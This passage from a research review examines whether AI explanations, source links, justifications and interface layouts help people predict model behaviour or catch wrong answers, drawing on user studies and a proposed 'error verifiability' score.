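Predicting a model may not itself catch errors, and it may not show designers which explanation leads to better decisions either, though it would be a convenient test. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, had reason to doubt that it would work. People must study the explanation when their task is to predict the AI, but they can ignore it when they have a decision to make.

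They compared two explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content of a meal was above a given percentage. One explanation showed four plates of food that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In a second, people saw the AI's recommendation and made the decision themselves. Of the 102 people in that experiment, 65 saw explanations.

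| Correct responses | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI, all meals | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI when its explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Deciding when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who saw similar plates resisted wrong recommendations much more often than people who saw lists of ingredients, but a designer who had run only the prediction experiment would have concluded that the two explanations were equally good. Preferences were misleading too. In the prediction task, 62% of people preferred the AI that showed similar plates, but in the decision task, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

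The difference in the last row fits the claim that people catch more errors when checking is easier. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Anyone who compares the meal with four plates of fries can see the mistake, while an ingredient list requires matching words to a picture. A small follow-up, in which 11 people thought aloud as they worked, complicates this reading. Many said that errors were easier to spot with similar plates, yet they agreed with more of the wrong recommendations when they saw those plates.

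The two tasks also differed in more than attention, because only the prediction task revealed the true fat content. The comparison covers one pair of explanations for one kind of decision, so prediction may be a better guide elsewhere. But the prediction task missed a 15-point difference in how well people resisted errors, so it is a poor substitute for measuring that directly.

### Language models that explain themselves

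A language model can describe its reasons in plain words, which ought to help people predict its answers more than a list of weights does. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with yes-or-no questions. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted its answer to a variation, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. They made the prediction first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, and then with it.

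The 28 volunteers predicted 61.4% of the answers correctly without explanations and 63.4% with them. That is about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The human results are weaker than Hong and Roth's claim that explanations consistently improve accuracy for people as well as for language models. For two of the seven kinds of variation, people's accuracy stayed the same or fell.

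The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a general criterion that also applied to the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition the explanation never mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct guess. One person wrongly predicted that the model would judge police work dangerous because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs.

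Language models that took the same test gained far more from the explanations, about 15 points on average for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which also used models as the predictors, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, depending on which model was being predicted, and corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions in the best cases. The paper treats this as evidence that the explanations are at least partly faithful to how the models decide. This is reasonable, since an explanation unconnected to a model's behaviour shouldn't help anyone predict it, but people may not gain as much. On the questions that Hong and Roth gave to both people and a language model, the model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

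*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models can do well as predictors without the explanations, which is a more basic problem with using them. The researchers asked language models to predict how smaller classifiers had labelled texts, for example whether a biography described a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. As in the experiment by Hase and Bansal, the classifiers were right on half of the texts, so a predictor that always gave the true label would score 50%. Yet predictors that saw only a description of the task and the names of the categories scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have shared at least 40% of the classifiers' errors.

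Explanations did little to help predict the model. On the biographies, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another used "Scholarship" and "Professor", which suggest the wrong profession. The predictors scored 71.2% with each method.

As a remedy, Poché and colleagues replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the predictor had to learn from the explanations what each label meant. They then added a sham explanation that only gave the real name of each class. The sham contained no information about how the classifier works, yet it scored higher than every real explanation. They recommend that future tests include a sham like this, more of the classifier's errors, and tasks that the predictor can't easily solve by itself.

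All their predictors were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so larger ones might make better use of explanations. The criticism also applies more to high scores than to improvements. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compared predictions with and without explanations, and a predictor's prior knowledge can't by itself explain an improvement when explanations are added.

### Using an algorithm in place of the person

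"Simulation" has a second meaning in this research. Instead of asking whether a person can simulate the model, a designer can simulate the person, using an algorithm to forecast which explanation will help her. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) proposes a way of doing this before running an expensive study with people:

1. The designer chooses the question that users will have to answer. It could be what the model will output, but it needn't be.
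2. She trains an algorithm to answer it from examples that include one kind of explanation.
3. She tests the algorithm on new examples and repeats the process for each kind of explanation.
4. She takes the explanations with the highest scores forward to a study with people.

The paper compared the algorithm with people on three such questions. For forward simulation, it used results from Hase and Bansal. For the other two, it used new studies with 80 crowd workers each, 20 for each kind of explanation. The workers answered questions drawn from the same examples as the algorithm's. The paper reports that the algorithm did relatively well with explanations that people could use and relatively badly with the rest. With 20 people in each group, the comparison can confirm only large differences between explanations.

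An algorithm of this kind resembles the ideal reasoner used to calculate the value of information, because it estimates how much an explanation could reveal to someone who made full use of it. It doesn't account for the effort that takes. An algorithm that read perfectly would score the highlighted and written maze paths equally, but a person might skim, get bored or decide that a few cents isn't worth the effort of checking.

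The method is therefore better at ruling out bad explanations than at identifying good ones. If an algorithm can't learn to answer the question after seeing many examples, the explanation probably doesn't contain what a person needs. Even then, a person may have knowledge that the algorithm lacks, such as what a churro looks like.

### Learning where a model fails

Prediction should help most when a model's errors are concentrated in cases that people can recognise. Suppose a person and a model are both 80% accurate over 100 cases, 20 of which are unusual. The model gets 8 of the unusual cases right and 72 of the other 80. If the person knows this and is equally accurate on both kinds, she can decide the unusual cases herself and accept the model's answers on the rest, which gets 16 + 72 = 88 right. If the model's errors were spread evenly, she would get only 80 right this way, however well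 she could predict its outputs.

An explanation could therefore help without making any answer easier to check, by revealing such a weak spot long before anyone had seen enough errors to notice it. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their experiments, they saw from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to invent apartments it would get wrong. Their participants had the same formula but mostly didn't draw the same conclusion. The researchers knew statistics and were looking for a fault, while the participants were trying to guess prices and saw the unusual apartments only a few at a time.

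With more practice, ordinary users might learn to do what the researchers did, but none of these experiments gave them much chance to. Hase and Bansal showed people 16 examples, and Arora and colleagues tested what people had learned about the model's answers, not about its mistakes. In a fair test, people would make hundreds of decisions and find out each time whether the model was right, and those who saw explanations would be compared with those who saw only the model's answers.

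People need feedback to learn a model's weaknesses this way, and in many jobs, such as lending, it comes late or not at all. A weakness also has to come up often enough to notice, so someone who uses the model every day could still miss one that affects one case in a thousand. When a developer replaces the model, its users have to learn the new one's weaknesses, whereas a person who checks each path against the walls of the maze can keep checking the same way.

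## Checking the answers of language models

Language models usually give reasons and figures with their answers, and sometimes quotations. These read just as smoothly when the answer is wrong. Only some of them let a reader check the answer, although the others appear to.

Suppose a reader asks a model whether feeding predators protects the nests of the capercaillie, a large grouse. The model answers yes and quotes an article in which feeding cut nest losses from 53% to 22%. It adds that losses fell by more than half, and that similar schemes have worked for other birds that nest on the ground. If the reader has the article, she can look for the quoted figures. She can also recompute the fall, which is 31 points out of 53, or 58%. But she can't check the claim about other birds without doing her own research. Nothing in the wording marks that claim as different, and she may well believe it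 after confirming the figures.

### Passages from the source and explanations from a model

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared evidence from a source with a model's explanation. They asked 162 people to judge answers that a model had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article came with five answers, ranging from the study's location to its main finding. About 30% of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had prompted a model to make those plausible. For the capercaillie article, the wrong version of the main finding named the right scheme but gave false figures.

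One group could open the whole article. A second saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked most relevant to the answer, based on shared words. The third saw a language model's explanation of the answer but not the article.

| Result | Whole article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
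| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (implied) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected (implied) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The implied figures are calculated from the two rows above them, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The small differences in overall accuracy between the groups could be due to chance, but people who saw explanations accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Irons and colleagues confirm that this group caught significantly fewer errors than either of the others. The three groups were about equally confident in their judgements.

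The paragraphs saved more than a quarter of the time and left accuracy about the same. They worked less well when an answer drew on several parts of the article, such as a list of threats to an animal. People then accepted fewer answers than those with the whole article, perhaps because they rejected whatever they couldn't confirm from three paragraphs. For short answers such as a location, the kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy. The researchers did this analysis by type of answer only after the main one, so its results are less certain.

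The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers prompted the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. They told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer and say whether it was correct, but the same model, GPT-OSS:20B, had written both the answers and the explanations. Anyone who believed the instructions had a good reason to check less carefully. The result shows how people respond to one-sided arguments that they mistake for a check, and an honest attempt to find errors might have helped them more. But chatbots also tend to argue for the answers they have just given, so the explanations themselves were fairly realistic.

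### Evidence that people open and links that they ignore

Irons and colleagues left out data from people who seemed not to have opened the supporting material, so their results describe the effect of evidence on people who look at it. Many people may not open such material outside an experiment.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 participants answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model. Its answers could be right or wrong, and could come with an explanation, clickable links to sources, both or neither. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links, as a good check should, made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, though they increased acceptance of right answers less than explanations did.

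Many people may not have used the links to check the answers, however. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report in *Show me the evidence* that participants in that experiment clicked on a source only 22 to 28% of the time. They suggest that the links may have helped because the sites looked credible rather than because of what the pages said. That could explain why people accepted more right answers, but a credible-looking site should also make a wrong answer more convincing. Overreliance more likely fell because the minority who clicked found the errors, which would be enough to lower the average.

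Kim and colleagues also found that people accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it didn't or when there was no explanation. A reader can notice a contradiction without consulting a source and infer that at least one statement is false. A wrong explanation can also be consistent, though, so this check doesn't catch every error. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and these had arisen by accident, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

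Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach by letting participants open two short documents on the same screen with a click. The 208 participants assessed a model's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. For each claim, they chose whether to use the model's verdict or "do more research". They all saw how certain the model was, and two of the three groups also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the model's uncertainty.

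| Result | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Right verdicts used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

All but three people opened at least one document. People who saw explanations opened fewer documents than people who didn't, but the differences in how often the groups used the model's verdicts could be due to chance. These explanations quoted the documents and showed how each quotation affected the verdict or the model's certainty, so readers could compare them with the evidence. This may be why they did less harm than the explanations in the experiment by Irons and colleagues.

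Every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. Choosing to do more research is also a weaker response than finding an error. People chose it for about a quarter of the right verdicts, probably out of caution. They used more than a third of the wrong verdicts, even though they could open the documents with one click.

An early version of the task asked only whether each claim was true. In trial sessions, people often read the documents and ignored the model, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit. When the evidence is short, reading it may be as easy as checking the model's account of it, in which case people have little use for the model's answer.

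In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review this kind of research and find that studies often conflate doubting an answer, checking it, finding the error and rejecting the answer. A person may doubt an answer without checking it, check it without finding the error, or reject it without checking anything. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured whether people relied on the answer, but few measured doubt or checking directly. They argue that sources make checking easier, while an explanation may only make an answer feel complete. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people were indeed less likely to want to ask a follow-up question after seeing an explanation, but links had the same effect.

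An easy check helps only if people do it, and sometimes they don't, even when the stakes are high. Courts in several countries have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that a model had invented, although anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation in minutes. A public database that Blanchard and colleagues cite listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. It can't be used to estimate how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody records the false citations that lawyers find and remove.

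The review also gives some evidence that knowing where a model fails helps people catch its errors. In one experiment it cites, people who read descriptions of an AI's typical failures detected more errors in three domains. General warnings that an AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. However, the descriptions told people about the failures directly, which is much easier than working them out from explanations of single answers.

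### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

These experiments compare kinds of support, but they don't provide a standard score for a particular model's justifications. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called error verifiability, which measures how well people who read the justifications tell right answers from wrong ones.

A reader first judges an answer from the question and the answer alone. This verdict and the truth place the answer in one of four cells, with names borrowed from medical testing:

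| Cell | Answer | Verdict without the justification | What a good justification should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive (TP) | Right | Accept | Keep the reader from rejecting it |
| False negative (FN) | Right | Reject | Show her that it is right |
| False positive (FP) | Wrong | Accept | Expose the error |
| True negative (TN) | Wrong | Reject | Avoid talking her into accepting it |

A reader then judges each answer with its justification. Within each cell, *v* is the share of these second verdicts that are correct. The score is the average of the four shares:

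*v*<sub>bal</sub> = ¼(*v*<sub>TP</sub> + *v*<sub>FN</sub> + *v*<sub>FP</sub> + *v*<sub>TN</sub>).

Suppose 90 of a model's 100 answers are right and a reader accepts all of them. Her verdicts are 90% correct, although she has caught no errors. Her share of correct verdicts is 1 in the two cells with right answers and 0 in the two with wrong answers, so her score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. Each cell counts equally however many answers it contains, so a model's high accuracy can't make up for her failure to catch its mistakes. A reader who ignores the justifications and repeats her first verdicts also scores 0.5, because she is right in the TP and TN cells and wrong in the other two.

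A higher score doesn't always mean better decisions. Suppose another reader rejects all 10 wrong answers but also half of the right answers in each cell. She scores (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75, but only 55 of her 100 verdicts are correct. Whether she is more useful than the reader who accepts everything depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

The score also depends partly on the reader's own ability. A reader who ignores the justification but thinks harder the second time and solves every problem correctly scores a perfect 1. To interpret a score, we therefore need to know who the readers were and how much effort they put into each verdict.

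### Nineteen students and three small models

Zhu and colleagues tested 19 university students on 40 answers to competition maths problems, half of them wrong. Each student judged eight answers with the model's justification and eight others without one, and had at most four minutes for each, with no paper or calculator. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% of the time with them.

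That difference is about four verdicts out of roughly 150, so the experiment doesn't show that justifications do harm. It suggests that they added little for these students, who could work out most of the answers themselves. To take part, the students also had to pass a test of judging model justifications and finding the faulty steps, so they were probably better at this than most people. Zhu and colleagues report the students' accuracy for right and wrong answers together, so we can't tell whether justifications made the wrong answers harder to catch.

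For all their other results, Zhu and colleagues used three small language models from 2025 instead of human readers: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The models could reason for a few sentences before judging an answer without a justification, but had to reply at once when the answer came with one. Zhu and colleagues chose this setup because it produced the verdicts closest to the students'.

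Zhu and colleagues measured agreement between the model raters and the students with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. It was 0.48 without justifications and 0.50 with them. They call this high agreement, but if a person and a model rater each accept half the answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that they disagree about one answer in four. They made the comparison only for maths, so their result doesn't show how closely the raters resemble people on questions of fact.

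### Accurate models whose errors are harder to spot

Zhu and colleagues scored the justifications of seven models released in 2024 and 2025, using 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. The table gives their results for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Answers right | *v*<sub>bal</sub> | Errors caught in the FP cell | Errors caught in the TN cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 46.9% | 72.3% |
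| Llama3.1-8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 59.5% | 76.4% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 88.2% | 0.788 | 50.6% | 76.8% |
| Grok-4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 7.1% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 7.3% | 26.3% |
| Llama4-Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 22.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3 | 97.8% | 0.653 | 15.7% | 35.5% |

The more accurate models scored lower, almost entirely because the raters missed more of their errors. There are exceptions to this pattern, although Zhu and colleagues say it holds on all five benchmarks. On the competition maths problems, Llama4-Maverick got 90.3% of answers right and had the highest score of the seven models, 0.833.

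The trend doesn't show that better models write more deceptive justifications, because better models make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones are probably on harder questions, where raters would struggle with anyone's justification. There are also few errors to study. DeepSeek-V3 got 98.5% of the competition problems right, which leaves errors on about three questions in 200, split between two cells. At that accuracy, some apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. A fairer comparison would have strong and weak models justify the same wrong answers.

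Zhu and colleagues also followed two of the smaller models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through their training after the initial stage of learning from large amounts of text. They conclude that this later training greatly improves accuracy but leaves verifiability flat or lowers it. In their own figures, however, both models' verifiability scores rose by between 0.05 and 0.13 on each of the four benchmarks reported. Most of the gain came from raters becoming much better at confirming right answers. The raters became slightly worse at rejecting wrong answers that they had already doubted.

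The score did fall at the stage when the models learned from examples of preferred responses, but only on the school maths problems. The raters caught 71.7% of Tulu's wrong answers in the FP cell before that stage and 60.2% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this kind of training makes every response more fluent, which removes the clues that would have given the wrong ones away. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the raters' scores alone whether fluency was the cause.

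### Restyling, hedging and adding new content

Zhu and colleagues then rewrote three small models' justifications without changing the answers. Some rewrites changed only the style, by numbering the steps, making the language more formal or removing repetition.

A second method compared the justification with other sampled responses to the same question. If the responses disagreed, the rewritten version marked the steps that might be wrong. A third method, used only on questions of fact, split the justification into separate claims and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge each one. The rewritten version included a note beside every claim that the stronger model rejected or couldn't verify.

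The table gives the range of changes in *v*<sub>bal</sub> across the three models. MMLU consists of exam questions, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that tend to get confident but false answers.

| Change to the justification | School maths | Competition maths | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New style | −0.080 to −0.015 | −0.017 to +0.030 | 0.000 to +0.043 | −0.014 to +0.026 |
| Comparison with other responses | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.024 to +0.061 | 0.000 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
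| Notes from a stronger model | – | – | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

Restyling lowered the score on every test with school maths problems and had small effects elsewhere. Removing repetition lowered scores the most. For Llama3.1-8B, it led raters to catch 19 percentage points fewer of the errors in the FP cell and confirm 14 points fewer of the right answers in the FN cell. A repeated number may look redundant but still help a reader follow the calculation.

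They also tried hedging, which means rewriting justifications to sound less certain. If a model's confidence predicted its errors well, hedging only its least confident responses should have warned readers about the ones most likely to be wrong. But hedging every response usually worked about as well, and the improvement was typically below 0.02. The models' measures of their own confidence evidently predicted errors poorly.

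Comparing responses improved every score in maths but didn't reliably help with facts. When two calculations disagree, at least one contains a faulty step that a reader can look for. But several responses can repeat the same false claim, and their agreement makes it more convincing. On TruthfulQA, comparing responses cut the share of errors that the raters caught in the FP cell from 42% to under 20% for Tulu.

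The stronger model's notes helped on both sets of factual questions. For example, the share of errors caught in the FP cell rose from 29% to 51% with Llama's answers to MMLU.

These results fit the information account, because new content helped and new wording mostly didn't. The experiment can show what information a justification contains, but it is a poor test of whether layout helps people use that information, because the readers were language models. Like the ideal reasoner of Proposition 1, a model rater doesn't skim or get tired, so it has much less to gain from a clearer layout than a person does.

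### Layout and human readers

Layout did make a difference when Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested people instead, in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. Each of their 125 participants reviewed ten solutions to school maths problems and had to say whether each was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. The wrong solutions contained deliberate errors, such as adding instead of multiplying or converting units incorrectly.

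People who read ordinary text caught 73.5% of the errors. The rate was 80.6% when people could step through the text with coloured highlights, 82.5% when the steps looked like lines of a computer program, and 85.6% when a diagram showed how each number led to the next. People took 57.9 seconds per question with the diagram and 64.7 with ordinary text.

The interactive versions listed the important figures from the problem beside the solution and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared. If a step used the number of tiles along the wrong wall, a reader could see the mismatch without rereading the problem. A patient reader could have found the same error in the plain text, so the benefit probably came from making the comparison easier, as it did with highlighted paths through mazes. The experiment can't show which of these changes mattered most.

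The two studies' results are therefore compatible. Zhu and colleagues rewrote prose as other prose, while Zhou and colleagues put the numbers that a reader needs to compare next to each other. The errors in Zhou and colleagues' study were also easier to locate, because the researchers had planted each one in a particular step. A natural next experiment would be to show both sets of rewrites to people and to model raters. If numbered steps helped people but not models, the likely reason would be that they save people effort.

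### A check or a second opinion

The notes from the stronger model raised the scores, but it isn't clear that they let anyone check an answer. A reader can confirm some corrections herself, such as that 7 × 8 is 56, not 54. But if a note changes the date of a treaty from 1846 to 1848, a reader who doesn't look it up is only trusting the stronger model instead of the one that gave the answer.

A second opinion can still be very useful. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and a stronger model flags 15 of the 20 wrong ones and 4 of the right ones. Someone who rejects the flagged answers and accepts the rest judges 76 + 15 = 91 answers correctly without understanding any of the notes. To do better, she would need some way to check the answers, because she can't tell the 4 false alarms from the 15 real errors, or the 5 missed errors from the 76 right answers.

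Someone who trusts the stronger model this much could just ask it the question. The three models whose justifications it annotated got only about 56 to 63% of the MMLU questions right in the earlier comparison, so much of the gain may have come from passing on a more accurate model's knowledge. The raters may have done little more than defer to its notes. This supports the information account, but it gives little evidence on whether annotated justifications let people check answers without relying on a model.

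Two extra groups of readers would help show whether the stronger model's notes let people check an answer or just give them a second opinion. One group would see only the model's overall verdict, without notes on particular claims. If they did as well as readers who saw the notes, the detail wouldn't be helping anyone check. The other group would see some false notes beside true claims. They would reject many of these notes if they were checking, but accept them if they were only deferring to the model. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Irons and colleagues ran such a test, although the explanations in the second experiment came close to being false notes, and people mostly believed them.

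Comparing several responses from one model raises the same problem. Participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues did this by hand, restarting a conversation to see whether the answer would change. If the responses disagree, a reader knows that something is wrong, but she needs a calculation she can redo or a source she can check to find out which response to believe.

### Whether the score answers the charge of circularity

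Fok and Weld judged which explanations were checkable after the results were known, so their argument can be criticized as circular. Error verifiability replaces their judgement with a number, but by itself it makes the circularity worse. A justification gets a high score because it helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. If that is what "verifiable" means, verifiable justifications help people catch errors by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

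The score is more useful if researchers measure it on one group of readers and use it to predict how well another group will do. Before an experiment, they could have model raters score two kinds of explanation, publish the prediction that people will catch more errors with the higher-scoring kind, and then test it. The prediction could fail, so it wouldn't be circular. Even a correct prediction wouldn't show why the explanation worked, since raters could score well because the answer was easy to check, because they learned something new, or because they deferred to a reliable second opinion.

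To test Fok and Weld's account, researchers would need to measure how easy an explanation is to check without relying on whether readers succeed. They could time how long people take to reach a reliable verdict when told to check, or ask independent raters whether a reader could confirm each statement without trusting a model. In a later experiment, researchers could leave out the instruction to check and record who opened the source and who found the error, as Blanchard and colleagues recommend. If people accepted a wrong answer even though its explanation was easy to check, these records would show whether they had missed the error or never looked for it.
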